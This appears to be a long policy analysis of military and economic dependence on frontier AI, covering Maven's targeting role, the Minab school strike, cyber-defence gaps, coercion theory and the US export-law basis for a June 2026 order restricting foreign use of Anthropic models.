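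Maven brings data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications onto a single map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target in the images, and a person checks the label. The software then uses distance, fuel and time to target to rank the aircraft or units that could make the strike. It also proposes munitions and directions of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

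Computer vision does not need a frontier model, because the military can train a much smaller one to recognise vehicles or launchers and run it on its own machines. Analysts use the language models in Maven to answer questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action, and a better model should improve all of these. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Those are the most specific figures available for what a frontier model adds, but they come from one person.

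Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude, which ran on classified networks separate from the public service. Claude may not have been the only commercial model used in the war. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reported that the US government defended one of Elon Musk's data centres in court by disclosing that it had used Grok, a model from Musk's company, to enable strikes on Iran.

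### The dispute over Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November, and press accounts differ on how far AI was responsible.

They do largely agree that the American records were out of date. The military had classified the building as part of a naval facility. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019. Nobody planning the strike saw the analyst's note, because it was in a system that was not connected to theirs. Other evidence was easy to find. The school had its own website, as Air Force Times noted, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

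People familiar with the case said humans were at fault, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Reviewers who saw only the old information had little reason to doubt it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a more damaging account from CNN. Three sources told CNN that officers ignored repeated warnings in the targeting software itself that the intelligence needed checking, and that they did so for "expediency".

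The case against the software rests mainly on Bloomberg's reporting. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that overreliance on Palantir's technology had contributed to the strike, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus accepted that AI had helped with targeting but believed that a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The language model was probably not the main cause. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot like Claude had apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

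These accounts can be reconciled. Maven could have recommended the site because the record was wrong, and officers could have approved it without checking because they trusted the system or were in a hurry. A more capable language model would not have helped unless someone had given it the 2019 note or asked it to compare old and new images. Central Command seems to have drawn a similar lesson. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the command has since tightened its procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence.

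### Research and logistics

There is much less evidence on military research and logistics. In research, AI could write and test software, search possible designs for a weapon or component, and analyse trial results. Frontier models help with harder problems, and engineers can use a hosted one for unclassified work. A defence contractor that lost its hosted model would notice at once, but the armed forces might not feel the effect for years, because weapons take so long to develop.

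The gains should appear first in military software. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in March 2026 that Claude was good at coding and that OpenAI's Codex was "coming up strong". But CSIS found no public confirmation that AI agents write any of Maven's code. If they do, they probably increase the amount of finished software less than the amount of code, as Demirer and colleagues found among civilian developers. Military software also has to pass security checks before anyone can use it.

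Logistics mostly involves predicting what forces will need, such as fuel and spare parts, and planning how to move it. Conventional software and small models can do much of this with the military's own records, so a cutoff from frontier models would do little direct harm. Language models help more with paperwork. Before sharing intelligence with an ally, American officials must go through a notoriously slow process of checking whether the rules allow it. Maven includes a tool that tracks requests to share intelligence, searches the relevant policies and sends out approved material. CSIS expects automating even part of the process could speed up sharing considerably, but gives no measurements.

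### Better models or better organisation

The history of Project Maven suggests that organising data can matter more than having the best model. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was its founding director, said that before such systems existed, analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If those figures are taken literally, software that did all the collecting instantly would have made analysts about 33 times as fast, while a model that did all the analysis instantly would have made them only 1.03 times as fast.

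In exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. An exercise is easier than a war, so the true saving in staff may be smaller. The saving almost certainly came from computer vision and from putting all the data in one place, rather than from a frontier model. Claude was the first frontier model on classified networks, and Palantir and Anthropic did not announce that they were bringing it there until November 2024.

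Once a system can propose targets quickly, human review becomes the bottleneck. If an officer needs half an hour to check one target properly, checking 1,000 takes 500 hours, which would occupy about 21 officers around the clock for a day. Planners can check some targets before a war begins, but the information may change in the meantime. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the system's output. A faster model makes that problem worse unless the military adds reviewers or trusts AI to do part of the checking.

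Striking more targets also brings diminishing returns. In July the head of Central Command reportedly told the White House that the military had mostly exhausted its list of targets in Iran. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein argued that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The outcome of the war was still in doubt despite a tenfold gain in targeting speed, but one war is not enough to judge how much AI is worth to an army, particularly a war whose political aims were so hard to achieve by bombing.

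### Armies that run their own models

A commercial cutoff may not affect an army that runs a model on its own classified machines, because the army does not depend on a public service. Any country with enough chips can do this with an open-weight model or one from a domestic developer. Intelligence services would also want to run their own models so that no foreign company sees their questions.

An army that runs a model locally still depends partly on the model's supplier, as the Pentagon discovered in 2026. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to supply models for classified networks, but replacing Claude was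 not simple. Michael said that connecting a model to such systems takes a lot of work, and that the Pentagon had relied on a single supplier.

The Pentagon chose to end that relationship and had several American alternatives, but a foreign army that lost its supplier might have none as good. NATO allies also use Maven, and depend on an American company to maintain it and on American developers for its best models. A local copy would protect them from a sudden shutdown if it could keep working without the supplier's help, but it would gradually fall behind the models other armies were using.

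### Whether defenders would fall behind

The strongest military case for keeping access open is the defence of civilian networks, which an army's private models do not protect. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country is in danger if its attackers use frontier models and its defenders cannot. Attackers can open ordinary accounts under false pretences, as the group behind the 2025 campaign did, or may get models from a developer in their own country. Hospitals and electricity companies are much more likely than attackers to obey a ban.

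AISI's measurements give a rough idea of what a delay might mean. AISI estimates how long a cyber task would take a human expert, and then finds the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, an attacker whose model is *m* months ahead of the defender's can automate tasks that are longer by a factor of

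> 2^(m ÷ 4.7)

On this trend, a model with a six-month lead can do tasks about 2.4 times as long, and a model with a year's lead can do tasks almost 6 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend. But AISI warns that the trend is not guaranteed to hold, and its tests do not measure how often a model that can do longer tasks would get into a well-defended network.

Most attackers do not need that ability. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful intrusions still result from basic failings such as missing updates, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. Organisations can correct these without a frontier model, and doing so would probably help them more than buying access to one. For now, a cutoff is therefore less dangerous to defenders than one would expect from the gap between models.

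But AI makes those failings more dangerous because it lets attackers look for them in far more places. In Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, NCSC head Richard Horne predicts that by 2028 hackers will use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale. Many organisations cannot replace it quickly, so they would have to rely on spotting and stopping intrusions as they happen.

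Defenders without a frontier model would still benefit from other people's access to one. When Google's agent found the flaw in SQLite, every user in the world could install the patch. But foreign defenders are unlikely to find the mistakes in how a particular hospital or power company has set up its network, like the five-step weakness that AISI found for less than £150. An attacker with a frontier model could look for such mistakes at a similar price.

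## Choosing what a cutoff is for and where to make it

A government may restrict foreign access to frontier AI to weaken a rival, win a concession, reward friends or keep a dangerous model out of circulation. Its aim determines whom it should cut off and for how long, and a measure that suits one aim can defeat another.

### Four aims

Denial is meant to leave a rival with fewer chips or worse models than it would otherwise have. The government imposing it makes no demands, so denial can succeed even if the rival never changes its policies. It usually has to last for years, and it fails if the rival finds another supplier.

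Coercion is meant to change what another government does. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) defines it as a threat or act to disrupt economic exchange unless the target gives in to a stated political demand. A cutoff without a demand may punish a country, but the country has nothing to concede. When there is a demand, the target has to know what it is and believe that giving in will preserve or restore its access.

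A government can also offer access as a reward. At the 2026 G7 summit in France, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest frontier models, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. This privilege has value only if other countries have less access. CEPA warns that allies would scramble for a place on a list that Washington could change at will.

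Finally, a government may hold back a model because it thinks the model unsafe. Restricting only foreigners suits this aim badly unless the danger comes mainly from abroad, because nationality is a poor guide to who would misuse the model. Restricting one model also makes little sense if others can do the same harm. A technique for bypassing safeguards prompted the American order of June 2026. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict.

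Governments often have several aims at once, and these can conflict. If officials say a model is too dangerous for foreigners to use, they can't easily offer to restore access in exchange for a trade deal.

### How states turn hubs into power

Farrell and Newman (2019) give the best-known account of this kind of power in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that global networks tend to become centralised, because new users join the service that most others already use and large operators have lower costs. Most traffic then passes through a few hubs. Companies build the hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over the hubs can use them against other countries.

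Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries the messages banks use to arrange payments. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that lost access had no comparable alternative.

A state can use a hub to gather information from its traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or to shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect". To do either, it needs authority over the hub and suitable laws and agencies at home. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no institutions for cutting off other countries. The order of June 2026 showed that it could cut them off from at least two AI models, whatever the order's legal merits.

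Woodward and Rogoyski apply this account to frontier AI but point out that the hub is a handful of products and the clouds that serve them. I think this makes it a weaker hub than SWIFT. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a programmer can switch models even if no one else does. Frontier models come from few suppliers mainly because they cost so much to train.

The power to cut users off also conflicts with the power to watch them. Anthropic could watch the spying campaign of 2025 because the attackers were using its service. If it had managed to keep them out from the start, they might have used a model that no American company could monitor.

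A government's power over a market is distinct from how concentrated that market is. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, while high-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, advanced chip packaging 8,100 and the machines that print the most advanced chips 10,000.

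The low score for models understates American power, because competing companies act as one supplier if they all have to obey the same order. The high scores further up the supply chain mostly reflect foreign companies. TSMC in Taiwan does most of the packaging, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print chips. Washington needs their governments' help to keep advanced chips from China, and those allies could withhold it if Washington acts against them.

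### When a threat works

A country may refuse to give in even if a cutoff would hurt it. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, compare what the target has if it accepts the demand and keeps its access with what it has if it refuses and loses access. The target will not accept a demand that costs more than the loss of access. Drezner adds that governments also think about later disputes, in which a reputation for giving in would hurt them. The two ideas fit into one condition:

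> p × L × T > C + R

*L* is the target's loss per month, *T* is the number of months until it has a substitute, *C* is the direct cost of conceding, and *R* is the later cost of having conceded. The factor *p* is how much conceding reduces the chance of a cutoff. If the target is sure that refusing means a cutoff and conceding prevents one, *p* is 1. If the target thinks the sender is bluffing, or expects to lose access whatever it does, *p* is close to zero.

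The sender must also be able to bear its own losses from a cutoff. If those losses would exceed the value of the concession it wants, the target can expect the sender to back down.

According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), *T* depends on switching costs, inventories, and the time it takes to approve new suppliers and build new capacity. Nobody can stockpile the future output of a hosted model, so the loss starts at once, but users may be able to switch to another model within days. A country that can no longer buy chips still has the ones it has installed, so it feels the loss much later, but it may then need years to replace the supply.

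The size of *L* depends heavily on how close the sender comes to controlling the whole supply. A standard formula for imperfect substitutes shows why. If a share *s* of spending on a service goes to suppliers that withdraw, the cost of getting the same service from the rest rises by a factor of

> (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily one supplier can replace another. With σ at 5, an illustrative value, losing suppliers with 95% of the market raises the cost by 111%. At 85% the rise is 61%, and at 50% it is 19%. The sender therefore loses more power when its share falls from 95% to 85% than when it falls from 85% to 50%.

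As Russia prepared for war before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the US-led coalition's share of its imported financial services fell from 94% to 84%, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues found in *Geoeconomic pressure*. They estimate that this roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia. A country that moved a tenth of its AI work onto machines and models it controls might likewise reduce its vulnerability to a cutoff by far more than a tenth.

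If both sides correctly judge the harm sanctions would do, the target gives in before the sender has to act. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, found statistical support for this in disputes over economic and regulatory policy, where most successful coercion needed only a threat. Studies of imposed sanctions therefore make coercion look less effective than it is. A government that begins with a cutoff, as Washington did in June 2026, has given up its best chance of winning a concession with little harm to itself, if it wanted one.

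### A dependent ally

The country in the earlier calculation loses about $500 million a month when it falls back on models that keep 80% of the gain from AI. If it needs a year to restore full service, it loses $6 billion in total. If the United States demands that it end a tax on technology companies that raises $1 billion a year, conceding would cost it $10 billion over ten years, ignoring interest. The country should therefore refuse, even if it is sure that the threat is real.

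The calculation changes if American cloud companies leave as well. Many users would then have nowhere to run a fallback model, and in the worst case the country would lose the whole gain from AI, which is $2.5 billion a month, or $30 billion over a year. With a loss that large, the country should give in even if doing so only halves the chance of a cutoff. This estimate excludes the loss of everything else the country runs on those clouds.

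*Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute report by Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), gives reasons to think that control of cloud services provides more leverage than control of models. In Britain, Amazon and Microsoft take 70–80% of cloud revenue, and fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. Customers can't easily turn to European providers, whose combined market share has fallen from about 26% in 2017 to 10%. By contrast, the report sees only moderate dependence on particular models in Singapore, because common software interfaces let developers swap one for another. Most developers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 switched to another model.

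The direct cost to the United States would be fairly small. If users in the country being cut off accounted for 2% of the $90 billion a year that the major AI providers earned in early 2026, the providers would lose $150 million a month. They could recover some of that by selling the freed capacity to others. Losing the confidence of other customers could cost far more.

Allies are also more willing to give in, because they expect fewer disputes in which the concession could count against them. Drezner contrasts two cases from the early 1990s. Washington withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, and after a change of government Israel agreed to freeze new settlements. Iraq stayed in Kuwait despite UN sanctions that did damage equal to about half its pre-war output. Drezner calls it a paradox that governments are keenest to coerce their adversaries but get more from their allies.

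That advantage shrinks with use. An ally that has faced one cutoff will expect another, so *R* rises. The ally also has more reason to pay for alternatives, which reduces *L* and *T*. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, a dominant state can gain from rules that limit its own use of coercion, because other countries then have less reason to protect themselves against it.

### China

*L* is small for models. American developers already refuse to serve China, so cutting it off from their hosted models would remove only the access Chinese users get through intermediaries, and those users could turn to domestic models. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China responded to chip controls by concentrating on cheap open-weight models that come close to the frontier.

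It is much larger for chips, since Huawei cannot come close to replacing Nvidia's output. But Washington has already used much of this leverage, because it cannot threaten to withhold chips it no longer sells. It could offer to relax its controls in exchange for a concession, but that would mean giving up some of the denial. On the other side of the inequality, the demands that matter most to Washington, such as restraint over Taiwan, would be extremely hard for Beijing to accept. *R* is also high, because both governments expect to be rivals for decades.

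China can also retaliate against the United States. According to Just Security, it has about 90% of the world's capacity for refining rare earths, which are needed for AI chips and data centres, and has already restricted exports of them. China used such restrictions to gain the advantage in trade talks with Washington in 2025. In Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman describe the resulting deal as a sign that the United States now faces the kind of pressure it used to apply to others. The episode also shows that an adversary may make concessions when it cannot replace an input quickly.

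The United States is unlikely to get major political concessions from China by cutting off AI. It may still be able to deny China computing power, since that does not require Beijing's agreement. A threat is more likely to work on an ally, but the United States seldom has a good reason to want an ally to have less capable AI.

### Deny, supply or guarantee

The main American positions differ over which of these effects matters most.

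Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for denial in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips. If China could not get them, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. They might then extend their lead, because AI would help them build better AI. Amodei thought cheaper training did not weaken the argument, because companies would spend the savings on more capable models. He said that the goal was to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that it should still share in AI's benefits for science and medicine.

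The argument depends on chips remaining scarce in China and on a temporary lead being very valuable. The gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 supports the first assumption. The second is harder to judge. If Chinese models stay only months behind with a fraction of the compute, denial will have achieved less than its supporters hoped, although China would still be unable to run as many agents.

David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, wanted the world to run on American technology. He proposed measuring success by market share and said the United States would be winning if American technology made up 80% of global compute in five years (MeriTalk). The share of chips designed by American companies is probably already higher than that. In March 2026, Sacks described the decision to let the United Arab Emirates buy advanced chips as a turning point in making American technology the dominant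 standard (Combs 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*).

His colleague Sriram Krishnan argued that exports also deprive Chinese companies such as Huawei of revenue, which slows their progress, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar point in May 2025 when he called the chip controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years while local rivals grew. Supporters of exports expect a lead in market share to last because developers get used to a supplier's tools. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* cites CUDA, the Nvidia software that many AI developers prefer, as the model for an entire American ecosystem.

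The Commerce Department's American AI exports programme applies this approach by promoting packages that groups of companies assemble for foreign buyers. It received 78 applications, three times as many as officials expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The Chinese news agency Cailian Press reported that the department announced the first 33 packages in November. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the programme should serve as economic statecraft and not just approve deals that companies would make anyway.

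The leverage the United States gains depends on what it exports. A buyer of Nvidia chips can run a Chinese open-weight model on them and keep doing so after a quarrel with Washington, while a buyer of hosted American models depends on the United States every day. But the more Washington uses that dependence, the fewer countries will accept it. After the June 2026 order, the economist Martin Chorzempa told Axios that fear of a shutdown was "a big advantage to open models" (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*).

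Supporters of guaranteed access want to remove the fear of losing it, at least for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that allied governments negotiate guarantees with the countries that produce frontier models. Sim and colleagues similarly advise any country that controls a chokepoint to keep it as a deterrent within an alliance and not use it routinely. They argue that reliable access keeps allies from spending heavily on duplicates and keeps them willing to help control chips.

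A guarantee is hard to make credible because a later government can break it. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say that assurances are never fully credible. A long notice period would help by giving an ally time to switch. A copy of the weights in an allied data centre would help more, but it would also give thieves another place to steal them from. Lutnick's offer to trusted partners is weaker than either if Washington can withdraw it without notice.

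A government could partly combine these positions by denying chips to China, selling widely elsewhere and promising allies notice before any cutoff. But it could not then use the threat of a sudden cutoff as leverage over those allies. Those arguing for each position also have interests in the outcome. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

### Six places to make the cut

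A government can act at six points between the chip factory and the user. The ratings in the table are rough judgements and assume that companies obey the order.

| Point of control | Speed | Reach | Reversibility | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Slow: installed chips keep working for years | Wide: limits every model a country can run | Medium: sales can resume, but buyers may have changed suppliers | Medium: affects all buyers, but gives them time to adapt |
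| Data centres | Medium: days if an American company operates the site, otherwise much longer | Wide: everything that runs there | Low to medium: the host state may take over the site | High: every customer of the site |
| Rented compute | Fast: days | Medium: any model, but only on the clouds that obey | High, if the cloud company keeps the customer's data | Medium: people who use the customer's services |
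| Weights | Fast before release, useless afterwards | Wide: nobody abroad can run a model whose weights stay at home | One way: a government can allow a release later but cannot undo it | Low for closed models, high for a ban on open ones |
| Hosted models | Fast: hours | Medium: all users of a model, but not of its rivals | High, though some customers may not return | High, unless the provider can tell users apart |
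| Individual accounts | Fast: minutes to days | Narrow: one customer, who may sign up again elsewhere | High | Low to medium: the customer's staff and clients |

Controlling a model's weights before their release is the only way to cut off access both quickly and widely. Chip controls suit denial because they limit both training and inference, and a rival needs years to get round them. They are also easier to check. The R Street Institute argues that export controls can work only where there is something physical to track, such as serial numbers and storage sites. A hosted model has neither, and a foreign user can hide behind a virtual private network. This is a strong objection to a ban on only some users, but a provider can still switch a model off for everyone.

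Chip controls alone leave a gap, because a barred company can rent the same chips in another country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, issued a rule to close this gap (BIS, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

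For coercion, rented compute and hosted models are the better places to cut off access, because the target feels the loss quickly and the sender can restore service quickly. Cutting off both works best, since cutting off only one leaves users an alternative. If a model is unsafe, the natural step is to withhold its weights and suspend the hosted version for everyone until the developer has fixed the problem. A government can reward a partner with almost any form of access except weights, which it cannot take back if the partner changes sides.

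### Microsoft's cutoffs in 2025

Closing individual accounts looks like the most precise option. Three cases from 2025 show how it works, although they mostly concern email and storage, not frontier models.

In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft cut off Nayara's staff from their email and Teams messaging. Nayara said that neither American nor Indian law required this, and sued in the Delhi High Court. Reuters reported that Microsoft restored service about a week after the cutoff. The EU had no authority over Nayara in India, but its sanctions took effect there through an American supplier. Nayara ran about 8% of India's refining capacity, so cutting off even one customer can affect many other people.

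A customer with warning and another supplier may lose very little from a cutoff. In September Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, without a government order. The *Guardian* and its partners had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and the company concluded that this broke its ban on mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the data within days of the first report, weeks before the cutoff, and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

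The facts of the third case are in dispute. President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft confirmed that a sanctioned official had been disconnected, but said it had been in touch with the court throughout and had never suspended services to the court itself. Both accounts can be true, since one concerns a person and the other an institution. By October the court was nonetheless planning to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative, according to *Handelsblatt*.

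## The legal power to order a cutoff

Microsoft closed accounts because of sanctions or its own terms of use. A government that wants to keep a model from foreigners in general needs a law that covers the service, and American export law mostly concerns things that leave the country. The United States has applied that law to AI chips since 2022 and extended it to model weights in 2025. In June 2026 it used the same law to stop foreigners from using a running model. Lawyers disagree about whether the law allows this, and no court has ruled on it.

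### From chips to weights

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company may need a licence because its product is on the control list, or because of who will use the product and for what. Each entry on the list has an export control classification number (ECCN).

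BIS put advanced AI chips and the machines for making them on the list in October 2022, and required licences for sending them to China. It rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of those operations in bits. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the main threshold of 4,800. In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

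The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, extended export controls to model weights days before President Biden left office. It created a control list entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations per second, 100,000 of them would take about a month to do that many, and Colossus 2 would take about two days. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country unless an exception applied.

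The rule also sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could generally buy the best chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. China and the other embargoed countries stayed under the existing strict controls. Every other country got a quota of chips for 2025 to 2027, and companies there could buy more if BIS approved their security.

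BIS deliberately did not restrict the use of hosted models. It explained that controlling where weights and chips are located would let people around the world keep using even the most advanced models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to the models. Seventeen months later, the Commerce Department treated that kind of use as an export.

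### The slow end of the diffusion rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the diffusion rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it had started to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, although many later accounts treat the announcement as its end. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the announcement and found that the planned rescission was not yet final. The office also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress, but BIS had not submitted it.

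Exporters were unsure which controls still applied. The diffusion rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents to another part of the regulations, and some exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed along with the rest of the rule. BIS told them in May 2026 that it still applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed most of the diffusion rule, including the entry for model weights, on 19 November 2026. It kept the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The entry for weights was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, though BIS was not enforcing it. The entry would have done little to cut off foreign users anyway, because users of a hosted model never receive its weights.

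### The grounds for the June 2026 order

BIS can send a company an is-informed letter telling it that it needs a licence from now on, without publishing the letter or asking for comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, often before it issued a public rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

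On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter of this kind about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg report. The order covered everyone who was not an American citizen or permanent resident, including Anthropic employees, wherever they lived.

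Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)**, a section of ECRA, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **15 C.F.R. 744.22**, a section of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

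Both have weaknesses. In a letter to Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether his department had followed the procedure ECRA requires before identifying an emerging technology. That procedure includes public notice and consultation with other agencies. Kessler later confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review but maintained that it did not have to.

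The military intelligence ground concerns a short list of countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But the law firm knows of no earlier case in which BIS used this ground to require a licence for every foreign person. The government could reply that a Canadian account may be a front for Chinese intelligence and that Anthropic had no quick way to find out. That reply would justify checks on customers more easily than a ban on all foreign customers.

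Even if both grounds are sound, they let the government require licences only for exports and similar transfers. The order could bind Anthropic's dealings with ordinary users only if answering their prompts counted as such a transfer.

### Is answering a foreign user's prompt an export?

ECRA defines an export as either shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter relied on both definitions.

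Suppose the insurance clerk in Nairobi uses Fable 5 to summarise a hospital report. The request goes to a server and a summary comes back, but the model that Lutnick named in his letter stays on the server. If the server is in Ireland, Anthropic exported the weights when it put a copy there. A licence for that export would cover the copy, not each request later sent to it.

If the user is a Kenyan student in Boston, the government has to show that Anthropic released technology or source code to the student. Under the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals its technology or source code, or when someone passes these on in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. The essay concludes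 that calling the exchange a release would be "a considerable stretch" because the student never sees the model's weights or code.

The rules for ordinary software support the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a converted version called object code. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Giving a foreigner in the United States a full working copy of a program in object code is therefore not a deemed export. It would be odd to apply a stricter rule to a foreigner who can only send questions to a program. This argument applies only to users in the United States, because sending object code out of the country can be an ordinary export.

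BIS has also considered online services three times:

- In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered companies that rent out computers for storing data or running programs. It concluded that this service was not subject to the EAR if the provider did not send the customer controlled software or technology. If the customer used the service to send such things abroad, the customer was the exporter (DeButts (2014)).
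- In January 2011 it applied this reasoning to a provider's own staff. A cloud company that is not an exporter does not need deemed-export licences for foreign administrators who maintain its systems.
- In November 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) turned to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. It again found that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit anything controlled to the user, as Morgan Lewis (2014) explains.

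These opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on them. They are strong evidence of how BIS understood its rules for 17 years, but they are advice to particular companies, and BIS can change its interpretation.

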